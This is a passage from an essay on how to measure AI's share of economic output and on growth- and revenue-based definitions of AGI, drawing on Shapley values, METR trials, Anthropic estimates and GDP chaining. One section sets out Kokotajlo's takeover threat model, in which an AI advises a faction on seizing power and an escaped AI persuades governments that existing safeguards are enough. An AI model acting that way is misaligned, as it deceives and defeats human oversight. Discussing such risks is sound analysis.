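The analyst adds $40 when starting and $90 when joining the AI, which averages $65.

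| Measure | AI | Analyst | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each produces alone | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| What is lost without each | $60 | $90 | $150 |
| Shapley value | $35 | $65 | $100 |
| What each receives | $2 | $98 | $100 |

If every worker in the economy were in this analyst's position, AI would account for 2%, 10%, 35% or 60% of all output, depending on the method used to divide it. AI produces most of the output only if we measure its share by how much would be lost without it, which gives the 60% figure. By that measure people also produce most of the output, since 90% would be lost without them.

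These losses add up to $150, more than the $100 there is to divide, because the analyst and the AI are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Separately they would produce a total of $50, so the other $50 would be lost if either of them left. This measure therefore counts that $50 twice, once for each of them. The opposite happens when they are substitutes. If they produced only $45 together, the loss would be $5 without the AI and $35 without the analyst, so $5 of the output would be credited to neither.

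Shapley's rule is the only one that always divides the full total, gives equal credit to interchangeable contributors, gives nothing to those who never add anything, and gives the same answer whether we divide two projects separately or together. But the shares depend on what we count as a contributor. Suppose we split the AI into a model and the chips it runs on, neither of which can do anything without the other. The work is the same as before, but averaging over the six possible orders now gives the model and chips about $43 between them and the analyst about $57. An evaluator could therefore raise AI's measured share of the economy by counting its parts as separate contributors.

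The other measures also have problems. The fee depends heavily on competition, since an AI company without rivals could charge the analyst almost $60. The loss without the AI depends on what the analyst would use instead. It is $60 if the analyst would have no AI at all, but only $5 if a rival AI would bring the joint output to $95.

### When payments add up to the total

Economics textbooks have a well-known case in which paying everyone for what they add uses up exactly the whole output. It requires two conditions. The first is constant returns to scale, meaning that a firm with twice as much of every input produces twice as much. The second is competitive markets, in which firms keep buying an input until one more unit adds no more than it costs. Each unit then earns its marginal product, the amount that one more unit adds:

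output = workers × marginal product of a worker + AI licenses × marginal product of a license

Suppose a firm has 100 analysts and 100 AI licenses, and its output in units is L^(2/3) × M^(1/3), where L is the number of analysts and M the number of licenses. It therefore produces 100 units. Losing one analyst would reduce output by about 0.67 units, and losing one license would reduce it by about 0.33. If each analyst and each license is paid that amount, the analysts earn 67 units in total and the licenses 33, which add up to the firm's entire output.

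In this formula, though, output falls to zero if the firm loses either all its licenses or all its analysts. Each loss is 100 units, so the two add up to 200, twice the firm's output. Marginal products add up to the firm's output because every license is valued at what the last one adds when the firm already has 99 others.

This also explains how a $2 fee can be a fair market price for something that raises output by $60. The analyst keeps buying AI until another dollar's worth would add only a dollar to the value of the reports. Tap water is cheap for the same reason, even though people can't live without it.

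If either condition fails, payments may not match marginal products. A firm with few rivals can pay people less than they add and keep the difference as profit. With increasing returns, which are common when a product is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, the marginal products add up to more than the total output, so the firm couldn't afford to pay every input its marginal product. This case may be important for the AI industry, because AI models fit that description.

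### What a firm's accounts record

National accounts divide output according to payments. If the analyst's firm sells $100 of reports and pays $2 for an AI subscription, statisticians count the $2 as spending on a service used to make the reports. The firm's value added is $98, and the AI company's is $2 minus the cost of its electricity and other purchases. The $98 goes to wages and profits, and the accounts don't identify any of it as the AI's contribution.

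Software that a firm will use for more than a year counts as an investment instead. Suppose the firm sells $100,000 of reports a year to households, and can rent an AI program for $2,000 a year or buy it for $6,000 and use it for three years. For simplicity, assume the AI company buys nothing.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP if the firm rents | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
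| GDP if the firm buys | $106,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $306,000 |
| The same, minus wear on the program | $104,000 | $98,000 | $98,000 | $300,000 |

The AI does the same work in every row. GDP is higher when the firm buys because it includes new investment without subtracting depreciation. If the analyst uses a free chatbot, no payment for AI appears.

Economists who divide growth among its causes usually credit each input according to what it is paid. If AI raises the firm's output from $40 to $100 and costs $2, they count most of the $60 increase as higher productivity, a category that also includes better management and every other improvement nobody has measured separately. AI company revenue would therefore leave out most of the increase, while GDP growth would include it without showing that AI was the cause.

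### Anthropic's estimate of time saved

Researchers can try to measure directly how much would be lost without AI by comparing work done with and without it. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated, for each of 100,000 conversations, how long a competent professional would have needed to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent doing it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. In one extreme case, planning a curriculum took 11 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

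To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Anthropic matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET. It weighted each task by its share of working time, which Claude estimated, and by the occupation's share of the US wage bill. It assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample, then combined the gains using Hulten's theorem. Anthropic estimated that if the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, about doubling its recent growth rate. Software developers account for 19% of the gain.

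The gain on each task is the natural logarithm of the ratio of old time to new time. Someone who saves 80% of the time works five times as fast, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61. An extra 1.8% a year for ten years is about 0.18 on the same scale. If every affected task saved 80%, that total would come from tasks making up only about 11% of all work, weighted by pay.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual time. On a scale where 1 means ranking the tasks perfectly by length, Claude scored 0.44 and the developers' own forecasts scored 0.50. Claude's result is impressive given that it saw only the title and description of each task. But the test covers only estimates of how long work takes people. Anthropic had no real-world data to check the equally important estimates of how long people spend when they use Claude.

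The conversation doesn't show the work a user does after it ends. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, and the user spends another 30 minutes checking and fixing the result. The time saved drops from 80% to 47%, and the natural logarithm of the speedup drops from 1.61 to 0.63. If every task needed a similar amount of work afterward, the extra growth would be about 0.7% a year instead of 1.8%.

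Anthropic acknowledges this omission and several others. The calculation leaves out differences in quality between Claude's work and a professional's, and the possibility that people bring Claude the tasks it is best at. It also leaves out new inventions and the gains firms make by reorganizing around a new technology. It assumes universal adoption but no improvement in the models, which have improved a great deal since. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller.

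Comparing with a competent professional also changes what the figure measures. A shop owner who drafts a lease with Claude may have been unable to write one alone, and without Claude might have copied an old lease instead of hiring a lawyer. The estimate then counts savings of a lawyer's time that nobody was going to pay for. In the analyst example, the equivalent would be replacing the $40 with what a more qualified person could have produced.

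### METR's trial with software developers

With a randomized trial, researchers don't have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, developers couldn't look more productive just because AI wrote longer code.

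The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take about 119 minutes with it. A developer who thought AI had saved 20% of the time would have put the unaided time at about 149 minutes. If people can be this wrong about their own work, their estimates are a poor basis for dividing output between them and the AI.

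If we measure the AI's contribution by what would be lost without it, the contribution was negative. An analyst with the same slowdown would produce about $34 an hour instead of $40, so the AI's contribution would be about −$6 an hour. The companies that sold the tools still collected their fees, which shows that buyers expected to benefit, but buyers can be mistaken.

Screen recordings helped explain the result by showing that the developers spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues also note that the developers knew their projects unusually well, and that the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for changes. AI might have saved a lot of time for someone starting a small program from scratch. Most of the developers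 used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, though the gap between what people perceived and what the trial measured is harder to dismiss.

#### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

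The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. So the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline. Some developers worked on something else while AI agents were running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

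METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell from the data how much larger. This problem will grow for anyone who measures AI's contribution by what would be lost without it. In the analyst example, that method requires knowing that the analyst produces $40 alone, but as AI becomes more useful, fewer analysts will be willing to work without it so their output can be measured. After some years without practice, they might also produce less than $40 alone.

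One solution is to compare two AIs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a program that trains AI models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Everybody had an AI they were willing to use, so participants had less reason to drop out. But the result measures only the advantage of one model over another, like the $5 the analyst loses by switching to a rival AI.

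#### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate measure of speedup doesn't show how much more valuable someone's output is. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

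The amount people produce can be just as misleading, because a large increase in one part of a job can mean a much smaller increase in the whole. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Using standard economic models, and assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him.

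### Autonomy as a way around the problem

OpenAI's charter seems to avoid these problems by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous". If only unaided work counts, there is no joint output to divide, and the AI in the example is credited with $10.

Counting only unaided work ignores most of what the AI adds. An economy of such analysts would be two and a half times as productive as before, but AI would get credit for at most a tenth of the economy's output. If nobody ran the AI alone, its actual unaided output would be zero. That may be acceptable in a definition of AGI, since OpenAI presumably wanted to exclude mere tools, but it makes unaided work a poor measure of AI's economic importance.

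Whether an AI needs help also matters economically because it affects how much AI can produce. An AI that needs an analyst's attention all day can't work more total hours than analysts do, while one that works alone can run in as many copies as the available chips allow. At current prices, ten unaided copies would match the $100 an hour that the analyst and the AI produce together.

Hardly any work is completely unaided. Even when an AI writes a whole report, somebody asked for it and somebody decides whether to use it. The same is true of employees. A partner assigns a contract to a junior lawyer and reads it before it goes to the client, but we still say the junior lawyer wrote it.

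A fairer condition is that the AI needs no more direction and checking than a person in the same job. An evaluator could test this by comparing the hours that managers spend on each. GDPval found that professionals took 109 minutes to assess a piece of GPT-5's work, but it didn't measure how long they would take to assess a colleague's.

#### Checking as a limit on output

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI contributes. In their model, each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing and knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

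cost to verify = checker's pay × time until mistakes show up ÷ checker's experience

A programmer learns about some errors in milliseconds, when the code fails to run, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a startup was a good choice. Experience helps people spot bad results early, but experienced people also cost more. If a checker with three times the experience needs a third of the time but earns four times as much per hour, verification costs a third more.

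AI's work counts as productive only if it is cheaper than a person's and somebody can afford to verify it. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share. They then combine human and AI work like this:

measurable work = people's own measurable work + verifiable share × AI's capacity

effective labor = (human steering and checking)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α

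Measurable work is work whose success a metric can capture, such as code that has to pass a test. The exponent α determines how important it is compared with steering and checking. Suppose α is one-half, and people supply 10 units of steering and checking and 10 of measurable work:

| AI's capacity | Verifiable share | Effective labor |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| 100 | 30% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 56 |
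| 1,000 | 3% | 20 |

Using ten times as much AI raises effective labor from 20 to 56 units if people can still verify 30% of its work. If they can verify only the same amount of work as before, that share drops to 3% and the extra AI adds nothing. The table has the same problem as the analyst example. In the row with 56 units, we would lose 46 of them without the AI and all 56 without the people.

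But the formula guarantees that people are essential, because it multiplies human steering by everything else. Without steering, effective labor is zero, however good the AI becomes. Catalini and colleagues chose this form partly because it is easy to work with. It can't be evidence that AI will always need people, since it assumes they are needed. The model also treats unverified work as worthless or even harmful, which is too strict, because a correct translation is useful whether or not anyone checked it.

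There is better evidence that checking limits output today. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI programming tools. Both AI assistants and AI agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, colleagues took longer to review each change, wrote more comments and sent more of the code back for revision. Measuring only the amount of code would have overstated AI's contribution, because it would have counted code that was still waiting for review.

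A firm can make its AI more autonomous by no longer checking the results. This raises the AI's unaided output, because a person no longer gets part of the credit, but the work is no better and clients have more reason to distrust it. The "highly autonomous" condition therefore makes sense only if the work is good enough without those checks, and an evaluator has to check the work to find that out.

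#### An algorithm with credited ideas

In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns on a power grid. Their algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without using randomness. Earlier methods either used randomness or were very slightly slower. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that this had been a huge open problem for decades and that his wife Dana had worked on it for about two years.

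The three researchers were unusually clear about how they and the AI divided the work. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the result, then simplified and explained it.

We can apply the four measures to the paper even though we can't put dollar values on it. Without AI there would probably have been no result, since people had been trying for decades, so the AI gets nearly all the credit by that measure. Without these three researchers, other specialists could have asked the question and checked the answer, so losing them would have reduced the value much less than losing all human checking. The AI alone produced an unverified argument, which was worth little until someone knew it was correct. The fee was whatever the computing cost, and it would have been the same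 for a proof that turned out to be wrong. Shapley's rule would give the AI and the researchers equal shares of whatever they achieved only together.

It seems the result should count, even though a strict reading of "highly autonomous" would exclude it because people chose the problem and checked the answer. Human mathematicians also work on problems that others have posed, and the referees who check their proofs don't get credit for the mathematics. If AGI means needing no more help than a human expert, the result is close to what we would expect AGI to look like in one field.

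In mathematics, people may soon do less of the checking too. Aaronson reports that on the day the algorithm appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture in computer science, with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI, because both may have the same blind spots, but Lean follows fixed logical rules, so it doesn't have this problem. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove. The model by Catalini and colleagues allows for such changes by treating any check that becomes measurable as ordinary work for machines, though there is no equivalent of Lean for a marketing plan or a diagnosis.

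### The spreadsheet objection

If we credit AI with everything people would lose without it, we should credit older tools in the same way. Suppose an accountant produces work worth $100 an hour with a spreadsheet and $40 without one. The spreadsheet produces nothing alone, but we would lose $60 without it, the same as with the AI. Its Shapley value is $30, only $5 less than the AI's. Electricity would get even more credit, since most offices produce almost nothing in a power cut. A definition of AGI isn't much use if spreadsheets and power stations can meet it.

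The AI can produce $10 on its own and the spreadsheet can't, but that is a small difference to base a definition on. Simple programs have also long sent out invoices without anyone's help.

A better reply looks at what happens when we replace the person instead of the tool. Suppose a trainee takes over from the experienced accountant:

| | With the expert | With a trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | $100 | $30 |
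| AI that mostly does arithmetic and formatting | $100 | $35 |
| AI that decides what to calculate and why | $100 | $90 |

These figures are invented for illustration. Most of the output depends on the accountant's skill when the tool is a spreadsheet, but hardly any does with the AI in the last row, so that AI must be supplying the skill. The loss without the tool could be $60 in all three rows, so it doesn't distinguish them. For the spanning tree algorithm, three other competent theorists could probably have done the researchers' part, but the original three would almost certainly not have produced a paper with a spreadsheet instead of the AI.

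The test works best when the trainee can recognize a bad answer. If only an expert can, the output still depends on the expert, even if the AI does everything except the checking. An evaluator would also have to run the test in many occupations, because an AI that can replace an accountant's judgment may help a nurse no more than a spreadsheet does.

I think this is the right reply, but it gives up part of the appeal of aggregate output. The original idea was to add up dollars without asking whether AI could match a person at any particular task. To keep spreadsheets out of the total, an evaluator has to ask what the AI contributed and how much human skill the work still needed, which is close to asking whether AI can do the job.

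## Economic growth and AI revenue as measures of the total

Economic growth and AI companies' revenue can both be measured without dividing credit for joint work between people and machines. In the analyst example, output rises when the value of the reports goes from $40 to $100 an hour, however we split the credit, and the AI company records its $2 fee. Nobody has to list tasks or hire judges. But growth is a rate of change, not a total, and revenue depends on prices that have been falling very fast.

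### Definitions based on growth

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25, growing about 32% a year instead of 2.8%.

Cotra wanted to describe AI's effects without arguing about its nature. The definition doesn't specify whether one program or many cause the growth, and it avoids questions such as "what if it can't love?" Filan worried that this made the definition too vague, and Cotra agreed that it wasn't concrete. For her forecast, she therefore pictured a single trained model that firms copy and use everywhere.

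Her full definition, quoted in Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), requires the tenfold acceleration only if people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. This makes it a definition of capability, so GDP figures can't show that such AI doesn't exist yet. Growth would be the same the day after a company finished training it as the day before.

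In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic growth to define how fast AI takes off. Under his criterion, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. Earlier definitions, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, were based on how long takeoff lasts, with a slow one taking decades or centuries and a fast one taking minutes to days. But it was often unclear what had to happen for takeoff to be complete. Anyone can check Christiano's criterion against economic statistics without deciding which AI caused the growth or whether it was AGI.

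METR cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a simpler definition of AGI, as AI that brings world GDP growth to 10% a year. In early 2025 he pointed out that developed countries were growing at about 2%, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. Microsoft had a stake in the definition because its contract with OpenAI then tied AGI to profits, but neither company can change the world's growth rate by making an announcement. Benjamin Mann also uses growth above 10%, compared with about 3% now, as a sign of transformative AI, according to *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*. Measuring growth doesn't require him to choose a basket of jobs or arrange trial hires.

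These thresholds don't avoid attribution entirely, because something other than AI could cause the growth. Several East Asian economies grew at about 10% a year for long periods while they caught up with richer countries. A 10% threshold therefore wouldn't mean much for a single country, though it is more convincing for the world as a whole. Kokotajlo considered space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thought it unlikely that any of them would speed up world growth within twenty years.

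Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They noted that becoming "10 times richer in 15 years" would require growth of 16.6% a year. If they are right, AI won't meet Nadella's definition in the next decade, however capable it becomes.

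#### Why growth doesn't measure AI's share

A calculation from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, shows how these thresholds relate to the amount AI produces. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, people's output stays at 1, and AI's output triples every year:

| AI output during the year | Total output | Growth | Threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 | 2% | |
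| 0.04 to 0.11 | 1.04 to 1.11 | 7% | |
| 0.11 to 0.33 | 1.11 to 1.33 | 20% | Nadella's and Mann's 10% |
| 0.33 to 1 | 1.33 to 2 | 50% | Cotra's 32% |
| 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 100% | Doubling in one year |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, and a little growth in what people produce would complete the doubling. By Christiano's criterion, this is just barely a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grew fivefold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only a third as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about a third in the previous four years, so takeoff would be fast.

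In the table, growth passes 10% in a year when AI's share of output rises from a tenth to a quarter. ParrotRobot's test, which requires AI to earn more than half of GDP, isn't met until after the following year. But which threshold is passed first depends on how fast AI output grows. If AI output grew by 8% a year and people's output didn't grow, total growth could never reach 10%, even after AI produced nearly everything. A growth threshold therefore can't measure how much of the economy's output comes from AI.

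### Kokotajlo's argument that growth comes too late

Kokotajlo thinks growth is also a poor warning sign. His main concern is what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that this point could come years before growth accelerates, though he doesn't claim to be sure that it will.

Part of his argument is that AI has to be cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers before it can speed up the whole economy. But a single brilliant AI that cost $1 million a day to run might be enough to advise a political faction on taking power. Running it for a year would cost $365 million, or about 0.0004% of a $100 trillion world economy, which is too little to notice in economic statistics.

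AI might also become good at politics or war before it could run factories, just as it has learned other supposedly difficult skills before easy ones. Even if it gained all these skills at once, companies would need years to design products and build factories, while a political takeover might take less time. An AI that had escaped human control might not have to conquer anything if it could persuade governments that existing safety measures were good enough, which many respected people would already be saying.

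One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so we should expect at least some extra growth before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that to accelerate growth, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it could probably also do the tasks needed for at least one kind of disaster.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism, where the decisive events for many of the conquered people came before the economic growth. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually said to have begun around 1760, and in his reading, world growth didn't really take off until about 1850.

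The best reply in the comments questioned this history with population figures. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. World population growth doubled between the same periods, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. When most people live close to subsistence, population is a reasonable guide to output, so output growth was already accelerating while Europeans were building their empires. Kokotajlo accepted that the industrial revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

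According to Kokotajlo, Christiano also remained unconvinced by the wider argument. He expects companies to deploy AI products much faster than earlier inventions, so each generation of AI will have months or years to speed up the economy before a much better one replaces it.

I think the reply about history succeeds, but it doesn't address the point about cost. An AI that only a government or a large company can afford could be decisive while adding almost nothing to output. That is a good reason to take precautions without waiting for growth, but it isn't an objection to using growth to define a large economic change, as Nadella wanted to. Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI companies would be a better warning than GDP, presumably because investors pay for profits they expect later.

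### How statisticians calculate real growth

Growth thresholds refer to real GDP, which leaves out changes in the general level of prices. To calculate it, statisticians combine quantities of very different things, such as haircuts and computers, using prices as weights. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), John Wentworth gives an example in which people buy three units each of apples and brass at $1 a unit. The price of brass then falls to 10 cents, and they buy 15 units of brass and still three of apples.

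At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. As in the farming example, the result depends on which year's prices we use.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. It stopped in 1996, partly because computer prices had fallen so far that the choice of year greatly affected the results. The bureau now compares each year only with the one before. It calculates growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, then takes the geometric mean of the two, which for apples and brass is about 2.02. It multiplies these annual results together to form a chain. The bureau wrote in a 1995 article, quoted in the comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, that the method will "in effect, use every year as a base year."

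When changes from one year to the next are small, chained growth comes down to a simple formula:

real growth = Σ s_i g_i

Here s_i is good i's share of spending at the time, and g_i is the growth in its quantity. If people spend a fifth of their money on housing, 5% more housing raises GDP by 1%. Chained GDP therefore uses spending shares as weights and updates them every year.

#### Wentworth's puzzle

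American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth thinks this figure is far too low. He was writing on a laptop with an internet connection, listening to streamed music, with a smartphone on his desk. He guesses that in 1960 the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if it was possible at all.

He explains that when something becomes very cheap, it gets very little weight. Growth over a long period therefore mostly measures the things that technology has changed least, such as housing. He concludes that the smooth growth of the past is hardly any evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Even after a sudden jump in AI, GDP might rise steadily because some things would remain expensive.

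Wentworth's main calculation uses fixed recent prices, a method the US no longer uses, although he says that chaining gives a similar conclusion over long periods. Chaining does give more weight to a good while its price is falling. Brass makes up half of spending before its price drops and a third afterward, so the boom in brass counts for a good deal in the year it happens, though another doubling of brass would count for less.

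One commenter further defended the method, arguing that growth should give extra brass less weight if people stop caring much about it, and that people will keep spending a lot on it if they still value it highly. The commenter showed that when each good's share of spending stays constant, real GDP measures people's welfare perfectly, no matter how far any price falls. Wentworth answered that he wanted to know what GDP shows about technology, not to measure welfare, and that for this purpose it matters that the goods with the fastest progress can almost vanish from the total.

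### Slow growth after full automation

The economist Philip Trammell goes further, arguing that growth could be slow even if machines did all the work. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell gives an example with two goods, an old one that we can call food and a new one that we can call medicine.

At first people have only food, and they produce 2% more of it each year, so GDP also grows by 2% a year. Then machines take over all production and make medicine possible. Productivity in both industries rises by 30% a year. People already have enough food that they prefer more medicine to more food, so the entire gain goes into medicine, and GDP grows by 30% a year. After about 15 years, people consume 66 units of medicine for every unit of food, and a unit of each has the same price.

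From then on the machines double food output every year but make no further progress on medicine. Each time food doubles, its price halves, so it stays at 1/67 of spending. Real growth is therefore:

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%

GDP now grows more slowly than it did before automation, even though the amount of food is growing very fast. If nobody had invented medicine, measured growth would be 100% a year, but people would be worse off.

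We can also follow this economy for ten years. Food rises from 1 unit to 1,024, while medicine stays at 66:

| Prices used | Growth in GDP over ten years |
|---|---|
| Prices at the start | 16-fold |
| Each year's opening prices, chained | 16% in total |
| Prices at the end | 1.5% in total |

The chained figure is much closer to the one at new prices than to the one at old prices. Someone who saw only the 16% could not tell that output of one good had grown a thousandfold.

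This resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which industries that don't improve come to dominate spending. Trammell thinks the two differ because Baumol's argument concerns goods that already exist. In Trammell's example, every existing good can become as abundant as we like, and the slow growth comes from something new. Jess Riedel replied that the result depends on what people want, and would be the same if medicine had always been available but nobody had been rich enough to want it. Riedel therefore sees the past as a reasonable guide, and expects AGI to cause fast growth as long as some people have goals without an upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

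Riedel seems right that the result in the example depends mostly on people's preferences. But this supports Trammell's main point, since nobody knows what people will want once they can have unlimited amounts of everything sold today.

#### Growth depends on the route

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, identifies a more basic problem with real GDP, which is that it can depend on the order of events as well as on what people end up with. Suppose food output grows by 5% a year, and then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. As people spend more of their money on quartets, GDP growth falls toward 1%. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls. People then have exactly as much food as if quartets had never existed, but real GDP is lower.

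We could rule this out in general only if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending the same way at every income. But richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food, a pattern known as Engel's law. Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which countries are better off at a given time, and to how living standards change over a few years or over centuries. He doubts only that we can use it to judge which of two possible technological futures would be better.

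Going back to the prices of some fixed year can give absurd results when AI produces vastly more of something than anyone would have bought at the old price. Trammell imagines that next year someone finds a very cheap way to produce caviar and invents a car that runs on it. GDP at this year's prices would grow enormously because of all the caviar, but the world wouldn't look very different. Riedel uses the example of the transistor, which cost around $1,000 in 1949. The world now makes almost a sextillion transistors a year, worth nearly a trillion trillion dollars at the 1949 price, or billions of times the size of the world economy. Base-year prices do suit a list of work that people do in the base year.

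Trammell still considers explosive growth a serious possibility. If robots can build everything, including more robots, their number grows at a rate equal to the share of output that is reinvested times the number of robots each could build in a year. He sees no reason to think the limit on this rate is low, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

But Trammell gives roughly a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts or the human touch, will permanently hold growth back before its rate has risen more than tenfold. New goods and other obstacles could also keep growth down. Overall, he puts the chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate, which is Cotra's threshold, at one half, even though he thinks full automation will probably happen.

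### What AI companies earn

Revenue is much easier to connect to AI than GDP is. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of the year.

The total is still small next to what people earn. The Iceberg Index's $1.2 trillion is 11.7% of US wages, which implies that US wages total about $10 trillion. The two companies' revenue is about 1% of that. Because they sell all over the world, a fairer comparison is with the world's pay, which Tom Davidson estimated at about $50 trillion. Their revenue is 0.2% of that.

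Revenue overstates value added because it includes the value of the chips, electricity and cloud computing that AI companies buy from others. Adding up revenue across companies can also count the same work twice, when one company sells to another. But a total for only two companies leaves out Google, the Chinese developers and everyone else.

Economists can avoid the double counting by calculating GDP for the AI industry alone. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek describes doing this by drawing a boundary around AI-related activity. The result depends on where the boundary goes. A chip factory that sells only to AI companies probably belongs inside it, but a power station that sells them half its electricity is harder to classify. A law firm that uses AI would usually fall outside, along with most of the benefit it gets from AI.

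#### Falling prices

Falling prices distort the total more than any of this. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In one case it fell much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost of a million answers therefore fell 750-fold, from $300,000 to $400.

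Suppose customers paid these amounts, and bought a hundred times as many answers at the lower price:

| | January 2025 | Less than 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sold | 1 million | 100 million |
| Revenue | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Value at January 2025 prices | $300,000 | $30 million |

Revenue falls by 87% while the number of answers grows a hundredfold. Under a definition of AGI based on revenue, this would count as a large step backward. But the $30 million is no better an estimate of what the answers are worth, because most of the extra buyers wouldn't have paid 30 cents.

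AI revenue has risen even though prices have fallen, so people are buying much more AI, better AI, or both. Suppose an AI company's revenue triples in a year while the price of a given level of ability falls to one-thirteenth of what it was. If its customers kept buying the same quality, they would now be getting 39 times as much. If they switched to a better and more expensive model, the number of answers would grow less, but each answer would be worth more. To calculate the industry's real growth, a statistician would have to estimate the dollar value of the model's improvement, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

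### What AI is worth to its users

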